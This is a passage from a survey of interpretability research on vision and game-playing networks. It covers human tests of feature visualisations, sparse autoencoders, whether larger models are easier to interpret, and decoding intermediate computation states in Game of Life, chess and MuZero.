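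The LPIPS scores are an imperfect guide to what people recognise. When Nanda and colleagues asked people to judge the images made without a prior, people matched the robust ResNet-50's images to the originals 99.5% of the time, compared with 54% for LPIPS. For the standard ResNet-50, the figures were 5% and 0.4%. LPIPS ranked networks in much the same order as people did, but greatly understated how recognisable the robust network's images were. People didn't judge the images made with the other two methods. The low scores in the last column may be partly misleading, because that search was designed to increase the same LPIPS distance that the test then measured.

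### Can a viewer predict what a unit will do?

People can recognise an object in a picture of a unit's feature without understanding what activates the unit. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested understanding with a forced choice. Participants saw nine reference images that strongly activated a unit of InceptionV1 and nine that weakly activated it. They then had to choose which of two new photographs activated the unit more. Some participants saw synthetic reference images made with the 2017 method of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, and others saw photographs from ImageNet.

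In the first experiment, ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic references and 92% with photographs. Without references, they were close to the 50% expected from guessing. They were also faster and more confident with photographs than with synthetic references. In a second experiment, 23 participants again did better with photographs, and those familiar with these networks did no better than those who weren't.

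Synthetic images help, but showing people photographs, a much simpler method, helped more. Photographs may have an unfair advantage when the test images are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to understand how a network responds to natural images, which is reasonable. But this doesn't settle Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert's argument that synthetic images are better at isolating the cause of a unit's response. For example, if a unit responds to grass, photographs of cows on grass would be enough for someone to pick out another cow on grass, without showing whether the unit responds to the cow or the grass.

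Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested that argument in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a square covering a different part. One square reduced the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more, which required some idea of which part of the photograph mattered.

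People were right 60% of the time without any references, probably in part because they could guess that the main object mattered. They were right 67% of the time with synthetic images, and about as often with photographs or a mixture of the two. Blurring everything in the reference photographs except the most important patch didn't noticeably help. These results are fairly good evidence against a large causal advantage for synthetic images, but the test may be too coarse to detect a small one, since a single square can hide both the grass and a cow's legs.

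In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the original forced-choice test on nine networks of various sizes. Synthetic images were significantly more helpful for a robust ResNet-50 than for a standard one, as Engstrom and colleagues' pictures would suggest. This narrowed the gap between synthetic images and photographs, but photographs were still far more helpful for both networks.

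The same experiments show the limits of this understanding. The two test photographs normally came from the extreme ends of a unit's range. When the researchers used slightly less extreme ones for the standard ResNet-50, accuracy fell almost to chance with synthetic references and dropped sharply with photographic ones. Geirhos and colleagues had proved that knowing a unit's extremes can't guarantee good predictions in between. The drop in accuracy suggests that this problem affects ordinary trained units as well as specially constructed ones.

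### Separating mixed features

If units are hard to understand because each one mixes several features, separating the features first should help. A sparse autoencoder attempts this by writing each activation a as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set:

a ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each dᵢ is a direction of length one, fᵢ is the strength of that feature in this activation, and b is a constant. Bricken and colleagues compute the strengths with a single layer followed by a ReLU, so none can be negative. Training minimises the squared error of the sum plus a penalty on the features' total strength, which favours reconstructions with few active features.

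In the two-unit example, the autoencoder could learn one direction each for cats, cars and lamps. It could represent the activation (0.7, 0.7) as a cat and a car of strength 0.7 each, for a total of 1.4, or as a lamp of strength 0.99. The penalty favours the lamp because its total is lower. That choice is usually right if objects rarely occur together, but it would be wrong for the occasional image with a faint cat and a faint car. Bricken and colleagues leave open whether networks are made of such features or the features are just a convenient description.

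In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) visualised such features in Stable Diffusion, which works on compressed codes instead of pixels. They searched for a code that maximises the activation of either one raw unit of a layer or one feature of a sparse autoencoder trained on that layer. Each search started from an image they had generated while strengthening the same unit or feature. Without this starting image, every search they tried ended in noise.

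One raw unit produced a jumble of eyes, noses, paws, feathers and fur, and the images that activated it most showed dogs, cats and bears. Another produced butterfly shapes at one stage of noise removal and meaningless patterns at the others. The autoencoder's features were much clearer. One consistently produced a human figure at two of the three stages tested, and the images that activated it contained people.

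The most interesting feature produced a synthetic picture of coloured strokes running from the top left to the bottom right. The images that activated it had no object or texture in common, but they shared this diagonal composition, which a person could easily miss without the synthetic picture. The strokes probably don't come from the starting image, because the images generated by strengthening this feature showed no consistent diagonal.

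However, the comparison is not like for like, because Szokalski and Modrzejewski chose different settings for raw units and autoencoder features. For the autoencoder features, the starting image was made with ten times the strengthening factor used for raw units. The clearest pictures also pushed the features well beyond their usual range. The diagonal feature reached 10.6, while its normal maximum is 3 to 4. The researchers judged the pictures by eye, for one layer of one model.

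Work on image encoders is broadly encouraging. *Interpreting and Steering Features in Images* trained a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's outputs, edited single features and generated pictures from the edited outputs. Some features corresponded to golden retrievers, some to image borders, and one to pairs of things. For many features, editing the feature changed the picture in a way that matched the images that activated it. This match is stronger evidence than an attractive picture, because the image generator can make almost any edit look realistic. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, found that the units of such autoencoders were significantly more specific to one thing than the units of the original models. Their score uses a network's embeddings to measure how similar the images that activate a unit are, so it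 doesn't directly test whether people understand the unit.

Many researchers now illustrate features with real images. *D-Scope* (2026), which studies newer image generators, finds the patch in each image that activates a feature most, then keeps the strongest of these patches. The forced-choice test results make this a sensible default, although patches could easily miss, say, a diagonal composition that spans the whole picture.

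### Choosing what looks familiar

All these methods allow the same kind of selection that produced convincing pictures from shuffled brain data. If one in twenty pictures looks meaningful by chance, a researcher who tries 30 units with four settings each will find about six, which is enough to publish. Szokalski and Modrzejewski found an example of this when one raw unit seemed to produce a house, but unrelated units produced the same shape with the same random seed.

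Selecting units that look especially easy to interpret may matter less than one would expect. Borowski and colleagues found that people predicted the responses of such units only slightly better than those of randomly chosen ones. The difference wasn't statistically significant, though the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest effect.

Selecting priors seems more serious, because researchers often choose them by looking at the results. Mahendran and Vedaldi set the strength of their penalties for each layer partly by judging the reconstructions. Szokalski and Modrzejewski tuned their settings by eye, mostly on the units with the most promising starting images. For each feature, they reported the better result from two noise settings. This is reasonable for finding a hypothesis about a feature. But familiar-looking pictures are poor evidence that the network's features are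 familiar if the researchers chose the settings to make the pictures look that way. Nanda and colleagues' table shows that changing the prior alone can move a network from 0% to 41%.

Someone auditing a standard classifier could train a robust version and get much clearer pictures, but these would show the robust network's features rather than those of the classifier being audited. The faint patterns that made the original classifier hard to interpret may also cause its mistakes.

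*One-Step is Enough* (2024) guards against hand-picked examples by showing the first five and last five features of the sparse autoencoder for each part of an image generator that it studies. Training starts from random values, so the numbering is arbitrary and these features are effectively a random sample. A random sample can't correct for a prior that makes every feature look familiar, so researchers should also settle on the prior before they see the pictures they intend to report.

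## Are larger and more accurate networks easier to visualise?

The smallest image classifiers are easy to visualise, but adding a single layer makes them hard to interpret. Some researchers think networks become easier to interpret again as they get better at their tasks. Tests with human viewers have found little sign of this among image networks from the last decade or so, although these tests cover only part of the range of networks.

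### One template per digit

The simplest classifier for handwritten digits has no hidden layer, which means that nothing comes between the pixels and the ten scores. The digits in MNIST, the standard collection, are 28 by 28 pixels, so each image is a list of 784 brightness values. The score for digit k is

s_k = b_k + w_k · x

where x is the image, w_k is a list of 784 weights and b_k is a constant. Arranging the weights for one digit in a 28 by 28 grid gives a picture, or template. The template for 0 typically has positive weights in a ring and negative ones in the middle, because ink in the middle is evidence against a 0.

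The classifier consists entirely of these ten templates and ten constants. Brightening a pixel by 0.1 changes the score by a tenth of that pixel's weight, regardless of the other pixels. The gradient is therefore the template itself for every image, and activation maximisation brightens the pixels with positive weights and darkens the others.

Even here, a single template can be misleading. The classifier chooses the digit with the highest score, so only the differences between scores matter. Adding the same pattern to all ten templates would change how they look without changing any of the answers. The difference between the templates for 3 and 8 shows why the classifier chooses one over the other.

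### What one hidden layer changes

Now put a layer of hidden units between the pixels and the scores. Each unit j has its own weights u_j and constant c_j, and applies a ReLU:

h_j = max(0, u_j · x + c_j)

s_k = b_k + v_k1 h_1 + v_k2 h_2 + …

We can still draw each unit's weights as a picture, but there is no longer one template per digit. For any image, some units are active and the rest are zero. The score depends on the pixels through a template that is the sum of v_kj u_j over the active units. Another image can activate different units and so give a different template for the same digit. A hundred hidden units have 2¹⁰⁰ conceivable on-off combinations, though real images produce far fewer.

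In the two-pixel world, suppose a network has to give a high score when exactly one pixel is lit. No single template can do this. With any template, the scores for (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the same total as the scores for (0, 0) and (1, 1), so the first two can't both be higher than the last two. Two hidden units are enough:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

s = h₁ − 2h₂

The score is 1 for (1, 0) and (0, 1), and 0 for (0, 0) and (1, 1). When the pixels add up to less than 1, only the first hidden unit is active and the template is (1, 1), so more light raises the score. When they add up to more than 1, both units are active and the template becomes (−1, −1), so more light lowers the score. Both units have weights of (1, 1), so their pictures are identical, but the first unit raises the score and the second lowers it. Activation maximisation from a dark image stops at (0.5, 0.5),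 where neither pixel is fully lit.

This is easy to work out by hand for two units, but not for a hundred units that each affect all ten digits. The algebra shows only that the template reading fails. Whether the hidden units respond to anything a person would recognise depends on what the network learned.

### Olah's curve

Chris Olah, who co-wrote "Feature Visualization", has suggested that interpretability first falls, then rises, and perhaps falls again as models get stronger. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), Evan Hubinger's interpretation of conversations with Olah, describes the idea. Very simple models such as linear regression are easy to understand. Somewhat stronger ones are confusing because they can't express the concepts they need, so they rely on muddled substitutes. For example, a weak network that can't detect a dog's head from every angle might combine fur texture,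 a patch of grass and a dark spot. Stronger networks can learn the proper concept. Olah expected that around human-level performance, concepts would stay crisp but become increasingly alien to people.

Hubinger thinks the final fall may happen only because the overseer is an unaided human. A person working with capable AI assistants might still understand the models.

Olah later commented on the curve in a discussion under *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, an online post. Olah had drawn it for a talk in about 2017 and wrote that "people shouldn't take this graph too seriously". It came from impressions of a series of image models:

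- A digit classifier without a hidden layer is easy to understand.
- One with a single hidden layer is very hard.
- Large convolutional networks trained on digits or on CIFAR's small photographs are perhaps slightly easier.
- AlexNet is noticeably clearer, with quite a few units that make sense to people.
- InceptionV1 seems clearer still.

Olah called these observations neither rigorous nor systematic, and suspected that several causes contribute. Weak models may be hard to read because their abstractions are confused, as originally suggested, but also because they overfit, memorising details of their training images. ImageNet is harder to memorise than a collection of digits, so the improvement may come from the data rather than the network. Superposition could also be responsible if later models happen to have less of it. Overfitting and superposition could interact, since a memorised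 detail occurs in very few images and can therefore share units with other features with little interference. The pattern may also be specific to vision, or to the models Olah happened to study.

These explanations lead to different predictions. If confused abstractions are the problem, a more capable network trained on the same data should have clearer features. If it's overfitting, more varied data should help even when the network stays the same size. And if it's superposition, single units should look muddled while suitable combinations of units look clear.

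### Tiny language models

Interpretability researcher Neel Nanda (not the Nanda who compared inversions with different priors) doubts that the curve holds for language. In an exchange quoted in the same post, Nanda points out that single-layer transformers are easier to understand than large ones, whereas tiny image models are very hard to understand.

The post replies that one-layer transformers may still be on the first, easy part of the curve, with today's large language models at the bottom of the valley. That is possible, but it makes the curve hard to test, because any confusing model can be placed in the valley and any clear one outside it unless someone specifies beforehand how strong a model must be to reach each part.

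A commenter in the discussion offers a better explanation. Words are discrete, which may favour clean, logical algorithms, while an image model has to use many of its weights to turn pixels into something meaningful. Another commenter asks what the vertical axis should measure. People might understand nearly everything a tiny transformer does, but only because it does so little. A larger model could have more behaviour that people understand and also a larger share that they don't.

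### Nine networks and 767 units

In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues tested the effect of scale with the forced-choice experiment, in which people use reference images to judge which of two new photographs activates a unit more. The nine networks ranged from GoogLeNet (InceptionV1), with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Most were trained on about a million ImageNet photographs, but two CLIP models were trained on 400 million captioned pictures. The researchers drew about 85 units at random from each network (767 in total), and about 30 people judged each unit. They collected more than 130,000 responses, of which about 76,000 passed every quality check.

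With photographs as references, people were right roughly 80% of the time for all nine networks. Most differences between networks weren't statistically significant, and people did worse on the two newest designs, ConvNeXt and ViT, than on GoogLeNet. The networks' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85% but didn't predict how well people understood their units. With synthetic references, people did worse on the more accurate networks. Networks whose decisions were more like people's were no easier to understand.

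This is good evidence against a large benefit from scale within that range. The experiment starts with GoogLeNet (InceptionV1), where Olah's series ends. It therefore shows that networks didn't keep getting clearer after GoogLeNet, but it doesn't test whether they got clearer between digit classifiers and GoogLeNet.

Zimmermann and colleagues couldn't include the largest vision model of the time, a transformer with 22 billion weights, because its developers hadn't released it. They think more models would be unlikely to change the result. The comparison of datasets is less clear than the comparison of model sizes, because the CLIP models learned to match images with captions, while the models they were compared with learned to name categories.

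### What the single-unit test leaves out

The experiment measures whether people can predict the response of one unit. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes a network stores each feature in its own unit. A larger network could have clearer features but spread each one over many units, and this test would not detect the improvement.

Looking only at single units seems to understate how much of a network people can understand. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports a blind comparison between pictures of raw units and pictures of sparse-autoencoder features. People rated 640 pictures per layer as interpretable, perhaps interpretable or not interpretable. The autoencoder features scored higher in every layer of a vision transformer, as one would expect if superposition causes much of the confusion.

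Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) demonstrated another weakness of the forced choice with a control experiment in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. They replaced the strongly activating reference images with ones from the middle of the unit's range, which show almost nothing about what activates it. People should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% on a ResNet-50 and 53.6% on a ViT, apparently by working out what the unit does not respond to. If every weakly activating image shows corn, for instance, the new photograph without corn is a good guess.

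In the original experiment, the ResNet-50 scored 83% and the ViT 80%. Measured from these new baselines, the ViT does better, with a gain of about 27 points compared with 23 for the ResNet-50. Small differences in the original ranking therefore mean little. However, the control covered only two of the nine networks, and correcting the baselines wouldn't by itself produce a clear advantage for larger networks.

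### Newer encoders

Colin and colleagues therefore designed two tests in which people could not find the answer by ruling out a wrong one. They trained sparse autoencoders on the final activations of six vision transformers. To show people what activates each feature, they used a synthetic picture, nine photographs and maps of where the feature responds. In one test, people clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected the feature to respond. In the other, they described the feature in their own words. The analysis used about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

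A click scores 50 if it lands on a spot with an average response and 100 if it lands on the spot with the strongest response. Agreement measures how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature are, as judged by a language model.

| Network | What it learned from | Click score | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | category labels | 80.3 | 0.493 |
| ViT-B | category labels | 86.0 | 0.519 |
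| DINOv2 | images alone | 71.0 | 0.433 |
| DINOv3 | images alone | 79.6 | 0.458 |
| CLIP | images and captions | 79.7 | 0.440 |
| SigLIP | images and captions | 71.4 | 0.443 |

All four newer encoders scored below ViT-B, which is about the same size. Superposition doesn't easily explain this, since the autoencoders should already have separated most of the mixed features. Colin and colleagues suggest that the newer encoders may have developed "superhuman" features that work well but make little sense to people, which would fit the last part of Olah's curve.

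A simpler explanation is that the test may favour networks that learned from category labels, because Colin and colleagues trained the autoencoders on ImageNet photographs and chose features that matter for ImageNet's categories. The features of the newer encoders also tended to respond over larger areas of the image, which makes it harder to tell what they represent. Networks with more concentrated features had higher click scores, with a correlation of 0.91 across the six networks. DINOv3, whose training explicitly encourages local features, did much better than DINOv2 despite being one of the most capable encoders tested.

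Zimmermann and colleagues had found no reliable link between concentrated responses and ease of understanding. They compared single units rather than averages for whole networks, so the results don't directly conflict. But six networks are too few to establish that local features are the cause.

The same applies to the finding that capability and interpretability are unrelated. With six networks, a correlation has to be above about 0.8 in magnitude to be statistically significant. The interpretability scores had correlations of −0.48 to −0.60 with ImageNet accuracy, and −0.54 to −0.77 with performance at dividing a scene into labelled regions. None was significant, but a moderate trade-off would produce similar correlations. The data do make it unlikely that more capable encoders are substantially easier to understand.

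People were also poor judges of their own understanding. They were most confident about DINOv2's features, for which their click score and agreement were lowest.

### Depth, width and accuracy

Olah's curve puts model strength on a single axis, but a "more complex" network may have more layers, wider layers, higher accuracy or harder training data, and these don't all have the same effect on visualisation. The effect also depends on whether the picture shows one feature or a whole activation.

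A layer's depth strongly affects how well a decoder can reconstruct an image from the layer's whole activations. Jia and colleagues decoded the last layer of a DINO encoder with a decoder of 125 million weights and reached 19.44 dB. Using 268 million weights raised this only to 19.56 dB, while giving the smaller decoder added information from an early layer raised it to 25.07 dB. Depth matters much less for single units. Zimmermann and colleagues found no substantial link between a layer's position and how well people understood its units, except in the two CLIP models, whose later layers were easier to understand.

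A wider layer could be easier to visualise because it has more numbers in which to store the image and less need for superposition. If a two-unit layer has to represent cats, cars and lamps, adding a third unit would allow one for each. But a wider layer may also learn more features. A four-unit layer that represents six kinds of object would again have to share some units between them.

In experiments, width has had a mixed effect on what can be recovered. Onoo and colleagues found that having more units was linked to greater tolerance of noise, but the link weakened in the higher layers. In language models, text was harder to recover from noisy activations of OPT-1.3b than from those of the smaller OPT-350m, and they couldn't fully explain the differences between models.

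Zheng and colleagues decoded three sizes of DINOv2, which store 384, 768 and 1,024 numbers for each image patch. The reconstructions had rFID scores of 0.52, 0.49 and 0.52, where lower is better, so those from the smallest encoder were about as realistic as those from the largest. The encoders may still differ in how closely each reconstruction matches its original photograph, which rFID doesn't measure.

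The same experiments show that a more accurate encoder does not always give better reconstructions. A simple classifier using DINOv2's activations was right on 84.5% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 68.0% for MAE, an encoder of about the same size. Yet MAE's reconstructions had a much better rFID, 0.16 against 0.49. MAE was trained to fill in hidden parts of images, which requires visual detail that a classifier doesn't need.

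### More varied training data

The best evidence for the overfitting explanation comes from *Understanding RL vision* (2020), in which Hilton and colleagues trained networks to play CoinRun, a video game where a character dodges saws and enemies to reach a coin. A program generates the levels at random, so the researchers could vary how many a network saw in training. They trained two networks for each number of levels. Two researchers rated eight features from each network by whether each one consistently picked out the same objects and affected the network's predictions in a sensible way. The table shows the average results.

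| Training levels | New levels completed | Features rated interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

All the networks completed more than 99% of the levels they had trained on. Those trained on few levels apparently memorised them. One network trained on 100 levels seemed to track the time left in a level using irrelevant objects in the background. With more levels, memorising stopped working, and the networks had to recognise coins and saws.

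Hilton and colleagues' explanation, the diversity hypothesis, is that features tend to become interpretable when the training data vary enough at the same level of abstraction. CoinRun varies the arrangement of objects but draws them in only a few ways. As the hypothesis predicts, they found clear features for objects in the third of the network's five convolutional layers, and much less in the others.

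The ratings are rough. For one of the networks trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The raters could sometimes guess how many levels a network had been trained on, and they stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. Hilton and colleagues consider the hypothesis "highly unproven". Still, the rise from under 20% to over 80% is much too large to come from small biases in the ratings.

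In CoinRun, networks that did better on new levels were easier to understand, but among Zimmermann and colleagues' nine networks, the more accurate ones were not. A likely reason is that all nine had already learned features that work on new photographs. If more varied data help mainly by preventing memorisation, they may do little for a network that no longer relies on it.

Interpretable features can still be hard to visualise. For the CoinRun network trained on many levels, activation maximisation produced only featureless clouds of colour beyond the first layer. Hilton and colleagues tried different penalties, objectives and training images, but none helped. They identified the features from patches of real game frames instead. They think the network detects objects using small configurations of pixels, a method that works reliably in the game but unpredictably on the much wider range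 of images an optimiser can produce.

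## Can a decoder show the intermediate steps of a computation?

The decoders described so far are mostly meant to recover a network's input. But a network that solves a problem in several steps may also compute states that are neither its input nor its output, such as the position that would follow a chess move. Pictures of those states could show which outcomes the network computes before it acts, which would help identify its goals. Decoding these states works well in a simple simulation but has failed on a chess network, for a reason that is hard to establish.

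### Moving a decoder to a later step

Wichers, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Visualizing Neural Network Imagination*, proposed training a decoder where the correct output is known and then applying it to activations from other steps. Suppose an encoder E turns a state s into an activation, and the network then applies the same step R repeatedly:

h₀ = E(s), h₁ = R(h₀), h₂ = R(h₁), …

The decoder D learns to recover s from h₀. The researcher then looks at D(h₁) and D(h₂), hoping to see the states the network has reached.

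This assumes that the network stores later states in the same format as the first one, so that if h₁ holds a state s′, h₁ is close to E(s′). Ordinary training doesn't require this, because only the network's next step has to be able to use h₁.

In the two-pixel world, suppose the encoder copies the image, so (1, 0) becomes the activation (1, 0). If a later step stores the same image at half strength, as (0.5, 0), the decoder returns a dim but recognisable version. If the later step instead swaps the two units, it stores the image as (0, 1), and the decoder returns (0, 1), a natural image of the wrong state.

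### The Game of Life

Wichers and colleagues tested the idea on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of live and dead cells that changes by fixed rules. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell becomes live if it has exactly three. Anyone can compute the true intermediate boards, so the decoder's pictures are easy to check against them.

In the published experiment, Wichers and colleagues trained a recurrent network, which reuses the same layers at every step, to take a first board and output the board several steps later. The decoder, the network's own final stage, also learned to rebuild the first board directly from the encoder's output, but it was not trained on the true boards in between. They measured the share of intermediate outputs that matched a true intermediate board in at least 95% of cells. This share averaged 0.99 over 42 training runs with three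 steps, and 0.93 over 33 runs with four.

The shared format came largely from the network's design and training. With three steps, the score fell to 0.56 when the decoder didn't also learn to rebuild the first board, and to 0.40 when each step had its own weights. These scores are slightly inflated because each is the better of two results, one with an extra training loss for the decoder and one without.

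The order of learning supports the idea that the network computed the final board by working through the intermediate ones. In runs with three steps, the decoded second board reached 98% accuracy about 5,500 training steps before the fourth and final board did, and the third board reached it about 2,800 training steps before the final one. The network apparently learned to compute the earlier boards because computing the last one depended on them.

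A harder version of the experiment uses a network that outputs only the number of live cells after the last step, so it never has to produce a later board. The network also learns to count the live cells in the first board from the encoder's output, which encourages it to use the same format at the start and end. A separate decoder learns to rebuild only the first board. The table shows the average correlation between the decoded boards and the true later boards, including the final one, with the number of training runs in brackets.

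| | Two network steps | Three network steps | Four network steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two game steps | 0.79 (8 runs) | 0.81 (5 runs) | 0.73 (9 runs) |
| Three game steps | 0.93 (7 runs) | 0.76 (8 runs) | 0.76 (4 runs) |
| Four game steps | – | 0.86 (3 runs) | – |

These correlations are high. If half the cells on the first board are live at random, the correlation between that board and the next is only about 0.12 under the game's rules, so a decoder that kept returning the first board would do badly. With so few runs, the differences between the table's entries mean little. When the network has more steps than the game, it can use two of them for the same board. In one example with a correlation of 0.87, two successive decoded boards matched the game's second board.

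### What a realism loss can hide

The extra loss is adversarial, so it trains the decoder to produce boards that a second network classifies as real. Without this loss, many cells in the counting experiment came out between live and dead. Wichers and colleagues point out that the loss trains the decoder only to produce a board that looks like a Game of Life board, not the correct one.

In the two-pixel example, an adversarial loss would probably fix the half-strength format by turning (0.5, 0) into (1, 0). It wouldn't fix the swapped units, because (0, 1) already looks natural. It could even make a mismatch harder to notice by removing grey, half-live cells, which are a sign that the decoder can't decode the activation properly.

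In the published Game of Life experiment, the adversarial loss usually helped. With three game steps and only two network steps, it raised the average score from 0.15 to 0.71. The scoring rounds every cell to live or dead, so sharper pictures alone can't explain the improvement. The loss seems to have led the decoder to the correct reading of the activation. But in the runs where the decoder hadn't learned to rebuild the first board, the score was about the same with the loss (0.43) as without it (0.44). Only a comparison with the true boards could distinguish these cases, because the loss makes the decoder's output look realistic in both.

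### A null result in chess

Wichers and colleagues report that the idea failed on a larger network trained on chess. It was an AlphaZero-type network, which learns by playing against itself and outputs a choice of move and an estimate of who will win. The researchers kept the network's weights fixed and trained the decoder to rebuild the current position from the first layer, and the position after the network's chosen move from the last layer before the two outputs separate. They then applied the decoder to the layers in between.

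Most decoded boards looked like the current position with a few pieces added or removed, apparently at random. In one, a rook disappeared and a queen appeared. Some layers gave legal queen moves, but not consistently, and the adversarial loss didn't noticeably help.

The network may have chosen good moves by recognising patterns, without searching through future positions, or it may have searched using a format the decoder couldn't read. In either case, the decoder would produce the same jumbled boards. Decoders can fail badly on unfamiliar activations even when the information is there, as the DINOv3 decoder did when it received a single layer instead of a combination of layers.

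A clearer positive result would also have been hard to interpret. The decoder had learned to produce positions one move ahead, so a legal move in its output might reflect that training rather than a move the network had evaluated.

The second explanation is plausible because planning rarely requires a complete picture. A person planning the day might think of driving to work without picturing every street. A chess network could similarly represent an attack on the king without storing the position of every pawn.

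### Look-ahead without whole boards

Another chess network does look ahead, but it doesn't seem to store whole boards. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the network that chooses moves for the engine Leela Chess Zero. It keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares. In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. Jenner and colleagues suspected that the network would store information about the rook move in the list for h4.

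To test this, they copied activations from a slightly altered position into the original, one square at a time. In layer 10, replacing the activations on the square where the third move lands reduced the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding that square, the altered square and the square where the first move lands, the most influential square had an average effect of only 0.55. A simple probe also predicted the third move with 92% accuracy.

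Jenner and colleagues used only puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version didn't, so the network may not look ahead in ordinary positions. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the work and found information about positions up to seven moves ahead, as well as signs of several alternative lines. These results don't show that the AlphaZero-type network also looked ahead, but a decoder trained to draw complete boards could easily miss plans stored in this way.

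Leela's own output stage makes a better decoder. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) used it to turn each layer's activations into move probabilities, removing whatever the later layers add but keeping their rescaling. Playing the moves read from layer 10 earned a chess rating of 1,082 in their tournament, compared with 351 for moves read from the input and 2,268 for the full network. The intermediate readings therefore contain information about good moves.

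In 8,648 difficult puzzles, the correct move ranked first at some intermediate layer, but the network finally chose another. The look-ahead tests showed similar but somewhat smaller effects on these puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favour safe moves too strongly. When they changed the activations in layer 13 to put less weight on countering the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

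This is much stronger evidence than the readings alone. A reading from layer 5 shows what the output stage would choose if the later layers added nothing, which isn't necessarily a move the network is considering. Until the last few layers, the move rankings were almost unrelated to the final ranking, and some of that difference could come from a change in the format of the representations.

### One readable state and one unreadable one

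Recurrent puzzle solvers are an unusually clear example of this problem. The model in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) solves Sudoku puzzles and mazes by repeatedly updating a high-level and a low-level internal state. To visualise its progress at each step, its developers updated the high-level state once more and applied the output stage. In mazes, the pictures seemed to show several paths at once, most of which then disappeared. In Sudoku, they looked like a search that backtracks from dead ends.

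Those pictures show the answer the model would give after one more update, so they don't show exactly what the two states held. *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning* (2026) decodes Sudoku grids from both states and calls the results "observational sanity checks rather than causal evidence".

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) introduced the Tiny Recursive Model, a smaller version of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model. Its output stage produces a Sudoku solution from the high-level state but not from the low-level state. The model still needs both, since its accuracy on very hard Sudoku puzzles fell from 87.4% to 71.9% when it carried only one state from step to step.

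*Latent Reasoning in TRMs is Secretly a Policy Improvement Operator* (2025) attributes the difference to training, which applies the output stage only to the high-level state and penalises mistakes in the output. This pushes the high-level state towards valid answers. The low-level state only has to help with the next update, so it can use any format.

A decoder can miss the intermediate steps if it reads a state that doesn't carry them. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* tested this by replacing one of the model's states with the corresponding state from a different maze. From the fourth step on, replacing the low-level state reduced the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 percentage points, while replacing the high-level state had little effect until the final output. In Sudoku, the high-level state seemed to hold the developing solution. Decoding only the high-level state would therefore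 give a fairly good view of the Sudoku computation but could miss much of the maze computation.

### Predicted states in world models

A world model predicts how a situation will change, so it is a natural place to try a transferred decoder. MuZero, a game-playing program, uses a world model to plan. Its encoder turns the current screen or board into an internal state, and its dynamics network predicts the next internal state for each possible action. A single prediction network estimates the value of both encoded and predicted states, which suggests that they might share a format.

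de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing MuZero Models*, found that they may not. They trained MuZero on a simple task in which a car has to build up enough speed to climb a hill. They then encoded every real observation from a successful run and compared the results with the states that MuZero predicted from the first observation alone. The two paths should have coincided, but the predicted states lay in a completely different region. The same thing happened repeatedly in other experiments.

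MuZero is trained to predict rewards, values and choices of action correctly, but not to make a predicted state match the encoder's state for the same situation. A decoder trained only on the encoder's states could therefore produce nonsense from a predicted state that works well for planning. de Vries and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for the distance between the two states, or training a decoder along with the rest of the model.

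In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) decoded MuZero's predicted states for two board games, Go and Gomoku, and three Atari video games. They trained the decoder to reconstruct the true boards or screens from states predicted up to five moves ahead. In the board games, the decoded predictions were accurate for the first few moves but blurred after 20. In the Atari games, small moving objects such as the ball in Pong often blurred or disappeared.

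Guei and colleagues also decoded the tree of possible continuations that MuZero searched in Gomoku, in which a player wins by placing five stones in a row. The decoded boards were clear for legal positions but blurred for impossible ones, such as those with a stone placed on an occupied point. They attribute the blurring to MuZero's unfamiliarity with such positions. However, MuZero's value estimates stayed accurate for about ten moves after the game should have ended. A predicted state can therefore be useful for planning even when its decoded image is meaningless.

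Training the decoder together with MuZero makes the pictures more reliable, but they then show what a MuZero trained to be decodable stores, which may be more than an ordinary MuZero stores. The decoder had no consistent effect on how well MuZero played, so the two versions may plan in similar ways, but they could also play equally well with different internal states.

The video model of Boduljak and colleagues mostly avoids the format problem because it learns to predict the activations that a fixed DINO encoder would compute for future frames. Decoders can turn these predictions into colour images, depth maps or object outlines. These pictures show the model's forecast, but not the intermediate steps that produced it.

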